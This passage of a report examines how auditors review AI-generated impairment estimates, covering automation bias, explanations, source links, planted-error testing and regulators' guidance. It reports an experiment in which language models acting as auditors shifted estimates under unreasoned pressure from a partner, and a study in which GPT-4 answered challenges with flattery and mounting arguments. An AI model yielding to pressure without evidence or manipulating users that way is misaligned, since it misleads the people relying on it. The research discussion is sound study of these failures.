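One objection is that the procedure takes time. The calculation takes minutes once the reviewer has the two rates, but finding evidence for them takes longer. Research that Holmstrom cites suggests that auditors often test management's assumptions instead of making their own estimate partly because they lack the data or knowledge to make one. Auditors would have to do some of this work anyway, because they need evidence for the significant assumptions. Huang, Xiao and Wang expect verification to add time overall, though they note that faster access to evidence could offset it.

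Firms can limit the extra work by reserving the procedure for estimates where it could change the result. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the final decision substantially. For impairment, that mostly means units with thin headroom. But a reviewer who looks up this year's headroom to decide whether to estimate first has already seen the answer. Someone else on the team could make that choice, or the firm could base it on last year's headroom and warning signs such as falling sales.

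Reviewers could also treat the first estimate as a formality. A manager who remembers that last year's discount rate was 9% can simply enter 9%. Software can confirm that the manager entered a number before opening the memo, but not that the manager thought about it. In Skitka's flight simulator experiments, telling students to verify every instruction made no measurable difference, and an instruction to "form an independent view" could fail in the same way. Requiring a source other than last year's file or the company's memo for each rate would make it harder to enter a number without thinking. A firm could also check whether its reviewers' first estimates nearly always match last year's rates.

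A wrong first estimate can become an anchor too. A reviewer who has recorded a rate of 10% may defend it against good evidence for 9%, especially if changing it looks like admitting a mistake. The Danish physicians committed to a probability before seeing the AI's result, and about a third of them then mostly ignored that result. The protocol's record could make this worse because a supervisor can see every change to the estimate. Recording a range, and the evidence that would justify a different rate, should make it easier for reviewers to change their minds, though this is also untested.

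This risk is greatest for junior staff, whose first estimates are likely to be poor. Asking associates to estimate first may still be good training, but the firm shouldn't treat the result as a safeguard unless someone more experienced has examined it. It probably makes more sense to give the task to a manager, a partner or a valuation specialist who has not seen the memo. Only one of the later reviewers has to work this way, because then the reviewers no longer all rely on the same document.

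Finally, reviewers who commit to their own view may reject good AI advice. The meal experiment suggests that this happens, and auditors in several experiments already gave too little weight to their own firm's AI. The danger is greatest if the reviewer has seen management's figure before making the "independent" estimate. A reviewer who has seen management's £156.4 million might record £150 million, then use that estimate to dismiss a correct warning from the audit firm's AI that the unit is worth £129.1 million. Reviewers should therefore make their first estimate before seeing either figure, and should have to give evidence for rejecting the AI's assumptions as well as for accepting them.

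## Explanations, uncertainty ranges and checks on the reviewers

A reviewer who must give evidence for accepting or rejecting a growth rate proposed by an AI system will often look first at the system's explanation. The explanation is useful if it makes the rate easy to check. If it only makes the rate sound reasonable, the reviewer may be more likely to accept the rate whether or not it is right.

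### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI system's mistakes, as developers had hoped. Its 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence level were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

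Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes there.

Later experiments found a condition in which explanations do help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the right exit from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

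In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, it reduced over-reliance because following the route was much quicker than searching for the exit. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, although they contained the same information. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

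An impairment memo is usually hard to check. It might contain four pages defending 2.5% growth, and checking them could take as long as finding a growth rate from scratch. A link that opens the trade body's report at the forecast itself makes checking easier, but it can't make an error in the forecast obvious. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Much of an impairment test is hard to verify because nobody can verify growth after year five.

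Experiments with generative AI mostly support this distinction. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 real entries to a social innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations without a rationale improved the evaluators' decisions, but recommendations with one did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance but did not substantially change accuracy, however persuasive they were.

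An explanation can also make people neglect information that they have and the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to predict hiring decisions from candidates' education and experience. Halfway through, the researchers also gave participants each candidate's score for personality fit and told them that the AI did not have it. Everyone made their own prediction before seeing the AI's.

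The extra score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, but by 15.0 points among those who also saw its reasoning at length. A shorter version of the reasoning had a similar effect. The reduction is small, and participants still benefited greatly from the extra score. But the reasoning reduced that benefit even though they had committed to an answer first, so making an independent estimate first doesn't fully protect a reviewer who knows about a lost customer from being swayed by a memo that explains why sales will grow.

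*On humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from accounting. Participants played a chief financial officer deciding whether to end a biased reporting policy. Investors already knew about the bias and corrected for it, so ending the policy could temporarily mislead them. Participants followed a language model's advice when it came with an explanation, but without one they tended to discount the advice and sometimes reacted against it.

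This experiment is good evidence that explanations persuade people in a reporting decision. It can't show whether they improve judgment, because an ethical dilemma has no agreed right answer. More persuasion could help an audit firm whose own AI correctly contradicts management. Commerford and Holman's insurance case, in which a detailed memo removed the gap between AI and human specialists, also suggests this. But the same effect would make a company's AI more persuasive when its figure is wrong.

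### Links to sources, ranges and sensitivity tables

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of source links, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults a fictional AI's answers to difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

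| What came with the AI's answer | People accepted it when right | People accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted many wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone reduced over-reliance by ten percentage points, but with an explanation as well, over-reliance was almost the same as with a bare answer. A typical AI-written memo contains both sources and an explanation, so adding links may reduce over-reliance by less than the result for sources alone suggests.

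Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked any of the links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. People may also avoid explanations that could be unwelcome. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes Alex Chan's experiment on loan decisions, in which people readily used an AI's predictions but were less eager to see the reasons behind them. An audit firm could require the reviewer to open the source for each significant assumption and copy the relevant figure into the working paper.

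Visible contradictions also seemed to help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. If the result holds for accounting, it would be useful for software to highlight a mismatch such as a 2.0% growth rate in the memo and 2.5% in the spreadsheet. Making the two figures agree without telling the reviewer could remove a useful warning.

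Another option is to present the case against an answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers after seeing evidence both for and against the claim. An impairment memo could similarly give the strongest argument for a write-down beside the argument for headroom.

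Uncertainty displays are harder to assess. For the £150 million unit, a system could report a single value of £156.4 million, or a range of £138 million to £182 million. The range makes it clear that the unit might be impaired, but not which assumption decides the matter. A sensitivity table does:

| Discount rate | 2.0% growth | 2.5% growth | 3.0% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | £159.1m | £169.5m | £181.8m |
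| 9.0% | £147.7m | £156.4m | £166.7m |
| 9.5% | £137.8m | £145.2m | £153.9m |

Six of the nine values exceed the carrying amount, but that count depends on which rates the table's preparer put at the centre. If the discount rate ran from 9% to 10% and growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, only one of the nine values would exceed £150 million. A reviewer who counts favourable cells would therefore be relying on management's assumptions again.

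Stating the break-even points avoids some of this problem. If the other assumption stays the same, the unit loses its headroom when the discount rate rises above about 9.3% or growth falls below about 2.1%. The reviewer can then look for evidence about those two thresholds. A trade body's forecast of 2% growth, for example, would matter because it is below the growth threshold.

Researchers don't seem to have tested whether ranges, sensitivity tables or break-even points change how auditors treat an AI-generated estimate. The nearest evidence concerns confidence levels and accuracy rates. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining only the AI's top answer when its confidence was high, and the alternative as well when its confidence was low. This seemed to make people less inclined to follow low-confidence answers, but it didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. They may have known when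 to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer. In Aghazadeh and colleagues' loan-application test, stating an algorithm's accuracy rate made little difference to how much weight volunteers gave the algorithm.

### Why questioning the model is a weak test

A reviewer who doubts a growth rate can't reliably test it by asking the AI system to reconsider, because the system's answer can depend on who is asking. It may change a sound rate or keep an unsound one.

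Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave language models the role of a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. The models estimated an allowance for customers who won't pay, a reserve for obsolete stock and a reserve for warranty claims. In one case, management had recorded an allowance of $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million.

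After each estimate, Wang sent the model a message saying that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low and wanted it reconsidered. The message gave no reason or new evidence. The objection came from the engagement partner, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Wang ran 9,050 of these follow-ups across 12 combinations of model and amount of reasoning.

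Compared with a neutral request to confirm the figure, the partner's objection significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the 12 settings, and the fellow associate's and outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. But when the CFO pushed for a figure closer to management's, the estimate did not fall in any trial in seven settings. For six of the 12 settings, the table shows the percentage of trials in which the estimate changed, with each percentage based on 36 trials.

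| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Peer: "too high" | Peer: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0% | 36% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 44% | 14% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75% | 100% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 100% | 56% | 81% | 42% | 33% |
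| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 100% | 100% | 44% | 94% | 8% | 100% |

Management had probably set every balance too low, so calling the model's estimate "too high" pushed it towards management's figure. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost entirely in the cautious direction. Sonnet moved in both directions in response to the partner. When the partner called the estimate too high, Sonnet lowered it by an average of 20% of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's expectation. In the $850,000 case, that would be about $220,000.

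A revised estimate can therefore be the reviewer's own opinion restated. For example, a partner who says that 2.5% growth looks high and then receives a well-argued memo for 2% has not gained a second opinion. The reviewer's influence is hard to see in the record, because the models' explanations usually justified the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases.

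Wang also tested hints of a reward, in which the partner mentioned a coming promotion round or the CFO mentioned a job at the client. The models' answers changed less than without the hint, and often described it as a threat to their independence. This suggests that an AI system could be useful where a client is pressuring the human auditor.

That benefit may not extend to the company's own finance team. Wang's models played auditors, for whom the CFO is an outsider with an interest in the result, but a model that drafts the company's impairment memo would be working for the CFO. Wang did not test that role, and the results for the partner give little reason to expect a model to resist the CFO. The CFO's objections in the study also contained no arguments, whereas a real CFO would supply some.

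The experiment had no correct answers and no human comparison group, so it can't show that the models' changes made the estimates worse or that people would have changed less. It does suggest that questioning a model with evidence works better. When the cases included three documents supporting management's explanation, the models' first estimates were closer to management's figure, significantly so in 11 of the 12 settings. A reviewer can test the estimate against evidence by giving the system the trade body's report and asking how 2.5% fits with it. Wang proposes instructing models to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested this.

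Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues found the opposite hazard, in which a model kept producing support for its answer when users questioned it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes their study, in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The consultants sent 4,339 prompts, many of them to question the model's suggestions. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics for its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it produced apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion, then used a wider range of arguments.

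The study is a useful warning but weak evidence about current systems. Downes points out that it used OpenAI's 2023 model, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. Defending a sound recommendation is not a fault in a model. Accounts also differ on the number of consultants; *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244. When the newer models in Wang's experiment kept their estimates, they mostly cited the lack of new evidence, which is reasonable when an objection includes none.

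### A second model as critic

Randazzo and colleagues recommend separate "judge" models that criticise other systems' output. For impairment, a judge model could read the board minutes as well as the memo, check every rate against its source and list reasons the unit might be impaired. It could do this for every memo without fatigue. But Walsh describes no test of the recommendation, and the gain depends on whether the judge model catches errors that the first model and the human reviewers miss.

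Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 memos contain a material error and the critic catches 70% of errors. It would catch 14 and miss six. But if ten of the 20 errors arise because the critic and the model that drafted the memos received the same incomplete budget pack, the critic would catch none of those ten and seven of the others, missing 13 in total. If it also objected wrongly to 15% of the 80 sound memos, reviewers would see 19 objections, 12 of them false alarms, and might start to ignore them. A firm therefore needs to know how many errors a critic misses and how many of its objections are wrong, as well as how often it objects.

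Using a model from a different developer as the critic may reduce shared errors, but it can't supply a missing document. The critic should therefore work from the original evidence, preferably before it receives the memo. Wang adds that two models reviewing each other could agree through deference, and the record would show only that they agreed. Having the critic send its objections to a person, instead of working out a joint answer with the first model, would avoid that. The person still has to check the objections, because they can be as persuasive and as wrong as the original memo.

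### Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them

A firm can find out whether any of these measures work by planting known errors in practice files and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags and records whether screeners notice. Researchers routinely use this method too. In the main test with the small and medium mazes, for example, people saw 30 suggestions, including six wrong ones at random positions, and the researchers counted how many of the wrong ones they accepted. Experimenters have also given auditors valuations with planted errors, as in the goodwill case with 84 auditors. It is unclear whether any audit firm tests its own reviewers this way on AI-generated estimates.

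An error should count as caught only if the reviewer acts on it, not if they note that growth looks high and then sign off. The practice files also need some sound estimates, as does any test of over-reliance.

Suppose a firm plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 28, or 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, the 95% confidence interval by a standard method (Wilson's). The average can also hide large differences, as in this hypothetical breakdown:

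| Type of planted error | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or tax rate | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70% to 99% |
| Growth or discount rate without support | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42% to 85% |
| Missing fact, such as a lost customer | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| All errors | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

These reviewers would be good at work software can already do, but apparently much worse at noticing what a memo leaves out. The firm would learn more by planting another 30 omissions than by planting more errors of every type.

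Small tests also make it hard to tell whether a new procedure has helped. If the reviewers caught 33 of 40 errors after the firm introduced source links, the improvement from 70% to 83% could easily be chance. Measuring a 70% rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 planted errors, assuming each catch is independent. If four reviewers shared those 320 errors, the result would mostly reflect how good those four people are at catching errors. Large firms could pool results across offices, but a small firm would probably learn more from discussing each missed error than from the overall rate.

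The firm could also use planted errors to measure how much reviewers depend on one another. It could give some managers only an AI-written memo and others the same memo with a senior's working paper that reports no problems. If managers caught 70% of the errors with the memo alone but only 45% with the working paper, the senior's sign-off would be making them less careful. This would be direct evidence of the dependence that makes three reviews catch fewer errors than three independent ones would.

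Reviewers who know they are being tested may catch more errors than they would in their normal work. Planting errors in live files would be more realistic, but a forgotten one could end up in a company's accounts, so practice copies are safer. The errors should also resemble real ones. A firm could take them from AI drafts that its staff have corrected, or from published cases such as N Brown.

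## What auditing rules and regulators ask of firms

Binding auditing standards already require auditors to look for evidence against management's estimate, whether a person or an AI system produced it. Regulators' newer documents on AI are mostly guidance and let firms decide how closely people must review a tool's output. That freedom is reasonable for many tasks but risky for impairment, because a tool's good test results are weak evidence that its next estimate is right.

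### Which rules bind auditors

AS 2501 binds auditors of companies listed in the United States, and ISA 540 (Revised) binds auditors in countries that have adopted it. In the Philippines, for example, the Auditing and Assurance Standards Council (AASC) approved it in 2019 as *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, which reprints the international text. International standards contain explanatory paragraphs that help auditors apply the requirements but don't add new ones.

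Most documents about AI have less force than the auditing standards. Guidance from the FRC in Britain and from the staff of India's audit regulator creates no new duties, so a firm could depart from it and still comply with the standards. Drafts, such as the IAASB's proposed standards on audit evidence and the ethics statement that UK accountancy bodies issued in June 2026, are not binding.

### What the standards require for estimates

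Under ISA 540, the auditor must find out how management chose its model, assumptions and data, and whether it considered alternatives. The IAASB issued the standard in 2018, before language models could draft an impairment memo, but an auditor who gets full answers should still learn whether an AI system proposed the growth rate. The auditor must also compare earlier estimates with what happened later, which could show that past budgets were too optimistic before anyone debates the new forecast.

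The auditor must then design tests that don't favour supporting evidence or exclude contrary evidence. For the £150 million unit, an auditor who checked only the sources cited in the AI-written memo would probably not meet this requirement, because the memo's preparer chose them.

The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate significant assumptions individually and in combination. Auditors who check a model only piece by piece, as Griffith and colleagues found many do, fall short of this US rule. Auditors must also find out why a company changed its method. KPMG's team needed to ask that question at N Brown, although UK standards governed that audit.

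At the end of the work, the IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised) — Requirements* requires the auditor to reconsider the original risk assessment, check whether management followed the accounting rules, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient before concluding that the estimate is reasonable or misstated. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must consider the effect on the audit opinion. The standards therefore already allow auditors to say "I don't know", which volunteers with access to a chatbot rarely did.

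Both standards also require a check for management bias. Under the US standard, the auditor must assess estimates together as well as individually. Suppose an auditor treats errors above £8 million as material. Management's figures for impairment, bad debts and warranty claims are all within a reasonable range, but each is £3 million more favourable than the auditor's best estimate. Together they add £9 million to profit, which is above the auditor's threshold. A company that used one AI system with similar instructions for all three estimates could produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

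### Automation bias in the standards and the ethics code

ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an individual audit, lists automation bias in its explanatory material among the biases that can affect auditors. IFAC's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that technology may reduce other biases, such as confirmation bias and groupthink, because it has no existing beliefs or desire to conform. That description fits language models poorly, though it is fair for a program that matches invoices. In Wang's experiment, several models changed their estimates when the engagement partner objected without giving a reason.

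The Code of Ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) goes further, requiring accountants who intend to use a technology's output to determine whether it is appropriate for their purpose. Relevant factors include whether someone has tested the technology for that purpose and whether the accountant can understand and explain it, or has access to an expert who can. The Code binds accountants where a regulator or professional body adopts it. South Africa's Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), for example, based its code on parts of the IESBA text, according to its *Final Pronouncement*.

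Unlike the auditing standards, the IESBA Code also covers accountants who work for companies. A finance manager who puts an AI-generated growth rate into an impairment model must therefore consider whether the AI system is suitable. But the Code doesn't specify how to test a growth rate, so a manager could formally comply by noting that the company has approved the system.

### The FRC's guidance on AI tools

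The FRC published its guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance was the first from any audit regulator and was not a response to known failures. It covers AI that auditors use to check an impairment test, but not AI that companies use to prepare one.

The FRC groups the risks to audit quality into three categories. One is that a tool's output can be deficient, either through one of the five faults described earlier or because of what the auditor gave it. For example, if an auditor asks for a summary of a long document without saying what matters, the tool may shorten every part equally and leave out something important.

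People can also misuse a sound output. In the FRC's example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. The auditor mistakes the result for a complete summary of the contracts and does not look for other obligations that might require a provision. Similarly, if a tool confirms that the discounting in an impairment assessment is calculated correctly, an auditor might wrongly assume that the discount rate is appropriate.

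Finally, the firm's methodology may fail to meet auditing standards even if the tool works and everyone follows instructions. The FRC warns that a tool covering every item in a population may provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing. For example, a tool could screen 300 cash-generating units for signs of impairment in minutes, but a methodology that treated "no signs found" as enough evidence for every unit would overstate what the screening had established.

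The FRC describes four ways firms can reduce the risk of deficient output. They can design the AI system carefully, for instance by splitting a complex task into steps. They can certify it, which includes testing it on typical, unusual and deliberately difficult cases. They can train staff and restrict when and how staff use it. They can also have people review its final output or, for AI agents, approve important intermediate steps.

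Reviewers need the competence to recognise a deficient output, and some uses require a specialist. That should rule out a new associate as the only reviewer of an AI-generated discount rate. The FRC adds that a review may involve forming an independent view to compare with some or all of the output. In its example, an auditor reviewing an AI-generated list of possible risks also identifies risks personally, but the FRC doesn't specify that the auditor should do this before reading the list.

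The FRC also suggests that tools explain their outputs and cite the information they used, so that auditors don't misinterpret the outputs. The references should help, but the explanations could make things worse, since experiments have found that people accept more wrong answers when the answers come with a plausible explanation.

Practitioners have made other criticisms of the FRC's guidance. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, Daniel Clark complains that automation bias gets only a single paragraph. The guidance mentions it in at least five places, but his complaint is largely fair, because the guidance advises firms to teach staff strategies for avoiding the bias and describes hardly any. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and tech, adds that small firms lack the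 specialist teams the guidance assumes and rely heavily on outside suppliers.

### When testing a tool can't replace reviewing its output

The FRC lets firms balance the four mitigations against one another. If a tool consistently performs well in testing and staff know how to use it, a firm may reasonably review its output less extensively. A simple example shows when this works. Suppose a full review catches 70% of errors and a light review catches 30%:

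| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors that pass a full review | Errors that pass a light review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

If a firm cuts its tool's error rate from 5% to 1%, it can switch to a light review and still let fewer errors through than before (7 instead of 15). But if the rate falls to 1% only on test cases and stays at 5% on real audits, the switch lets 35 errors through, more than twice as many as before.

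There are good reasons to expect such a gap for impairment. Testers can check a summary of board minutes against the minutes, but a terminal value has no known correct answer, so they can only ask whether experts consider it reasonable. A tool tested in stable years may also do worse in a downturn, when more companies need write-downs. And the test covers only the audit firm's tool. If the company's budget doesn't reflect the loss of a customer, a well-tested audit tool that relies on that budget will miss the loss too.

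The FRC acknowledges that central testing provides less confidence when auditors can influence how a tool works, such as by writing their own prompts. It says a more extensive review may be appropriate in those cases.

Its two worked examples, about board minutes and sales contracts, also offer little support for a light review of estimates. In the first, a tool summarises the minutes to help auditors assess risk, but the auditors must still read the minutes. The hypothetical firm considered a lighter review but decided that current models might not be consistent enough. In the second, a tool scores contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue incorrectly. Nobody checks every score, but auditors test the high-scoring contracts in detail. A wrong score can still cause them to miss a contract, but it affects only which contracts they test, whereas an AI-generated value in use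 can determine whether the company reports a loss.

Relying on AI makes more sense for mechanical parts of an impairment review, such as recalculating the model, extracting rates from documents or finding differences between the memo and the spreadsheet. A firm can check the AI's output on these tasks against known answers and let reviewers use the time saved to examine the growth rate. Relying on AI can also make sense when headroom is so wide that no plausible error in the rates would change the result, provided someone has checked the cash flows.

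### India's approach

In July 2026, staff at India's National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) set out ten principles for technology in audits. Under the *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026), how thoroughly a firm validates a tool depends on the risk the tool poses, so a translation aid needs less validation than an agent that selects and tests samples. How well an auditor must understand and document a particular output depends instead on how material that output is to the audit opinion.

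This distinction applies well to impairment. A tool may have passed every test, but an auditor who relies on it to value a £150 million unit still has to understand where the discount rate came from. A careful firm could reach the same conclusion from the FRC's guidance, which tells firms to consider how much harm an undetected error would do. But NFRA's version makes it harder for a firm to cite a tool's certification to justify not examining its output.

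NFRA's staff also treat automation bias more seriously, warning that over-reliance may breach the ethical duty of competence and due care. They tell firms not to let efficiency gains reduce the time for review and challenge. This is relevant to a junior auditor whose firm cuts the hours budget because AI now drafts the working papers.

The paper presents each principle as an explanation of an existing obligation, so an Indian auditor who accepts an AI-generated figure without evaluating it could breach the underlying auditing standard. The paper itself is not a binding standard, and its disclaimer states that it does not represent the official policy of NFRA or the government.

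### Whether firms know if AI improves their audits

In 2025, the FRC found that the six largest UK audit firms did not formally measure how AI affected audit quality. A firm could know how many teams used a tool but not whether those teams found more misstatements. Without that information, it has little basis for deciding how far to reduce human review.

There is no clear public evidence that this has changed. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) reports that firms are adopting repeated testing, continuing monitoring and procedures for escalating unusual behaviour, although adoption varies significantly. The FRC notes in its 2026 guidance that monitoring a tool's effect on audit quality may provide valuable information, but it does not require firms to do so. KPMG's Project Exponential compared AI agents with a human audit team, but press reports of the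 trial gave no error counts.

A formal measure would have to include more than hours saved or users trained. Firms could record how often reviewers changed an AI-supported conclusion, and have other experts re-examine a sample of accepted estimates. Even then, a low rate of changes could mean either that the tool was accurate or that reviewers were accepting whatever it produced.

### Changes under way

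The IAASB is revising its three main standards on audit evidence and responses to risk. Its members unanimously approved the drafts in June 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). The consultation closes on 15 December (IAASB, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*).

*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate, not just consider, whether information is relevant and reliable. Depending on the circumstances, they would look at its accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias. Completeness may matter most for an AI-written memo, which can omit facts such as the lost customer. The drafts would also extend the ban on favouring supporting evidence to auditors' responses to all assessed risks. Auditors would have to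 step back at one more point to consider whether their evidence is sufficient.

Another proposal, from the IAASB, would drop the current requirement that auditors test every material balance directly, however low they judge the risk. In narrow circumstances, auditors could instead rely only on tests of the company's controls. They couldn't do this for a significant risk, so a unit with thin headroom should normally still get direct testing. But this protection depends on the auditor recognising the risk. If an AI tool wrongly rated the unit as low risk and the team accepted the rating, the unit might get less testing than it does today.

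The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards containing these changes. They would apply to accounting periods beginning about 18 months later, so for a company with a December year end, the first audit under the new rules would probably be for 2030. The plan also schedules a review of how well ISA 540 is working, to be completed by the end of 2026.

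Guidance should arrive sooner. The IAASB has published the first of four guides on managing the quality of AI tools. The guides add no requirements. The one most relevant to reviewers covers using and overseeing AI during an audit and is due in April or May 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

In the United States, the PCAOB has no current project to revise AS 2501. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists research on technology and planned staff guidance on "super intelligence", apparently its term for AI. The guidance would cover both companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it, so it could deal with AI-generated estimates more directly than the FRC's guidance does. The PCAOB gives no publication date. Its amended standard on firms' quality control systems, QC 1000, takes effect on 15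 December 2026.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

The FRC and NFRA insist that people remain responsible for an audit, whatever tools they use. This stops auditors from blaming the software, but it may not make them check its work.

The experimental evidence on whether accountability reduces automation errors is mixed. In the study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors. In a later experiment with students, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability helped when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have responded less because they already felt responsible for flying safely. Auditors sign opinions and face fines, so they probably already feel responsible too, more like the pilots than the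 students.

Existing accountability has not been enough. Audit partners were personally responsible long before firms adopted AI, yet inspectors keep finding significant deficiencies in work on estimates, though there might have been more without that responsibility. A penalty can take years, as it did for N Brown's auditors, while a junior is appraised within months. If the appraisal rewards staying within budget and closing open questions, the junior is accountable mainly for things that discourage challenge. Firms could instead hold reviewers accountable for documenting what evidence they sought against the estimate and why they accepted or rejected it.

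In *Can Artificial Intelligence Reduce the Effect of Independence Conflicts on Audit Firm Liability?*, Libby and Witz (2024) found that mock jurors held a conflict of interest against an audit firm less when AI had done the work. If real jurors react the same way, firms have a legal incentive to use AI on contentious estimates even when it doesn't improve them.

Evidence from medicine suggests that jurors may punish people for overriding AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The experiment is only a rough guide to auditing, because the bleed was plainly there, whereas a growth rate is a matter of judgement, and few audit disputes reach a jury. But auditors who expect similar treatment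 would think harder before dismissing their own firm's AI when it values the unit at £129.1 million. They might also accept a wrong warning from it, because agreeing would be easier to defend later.
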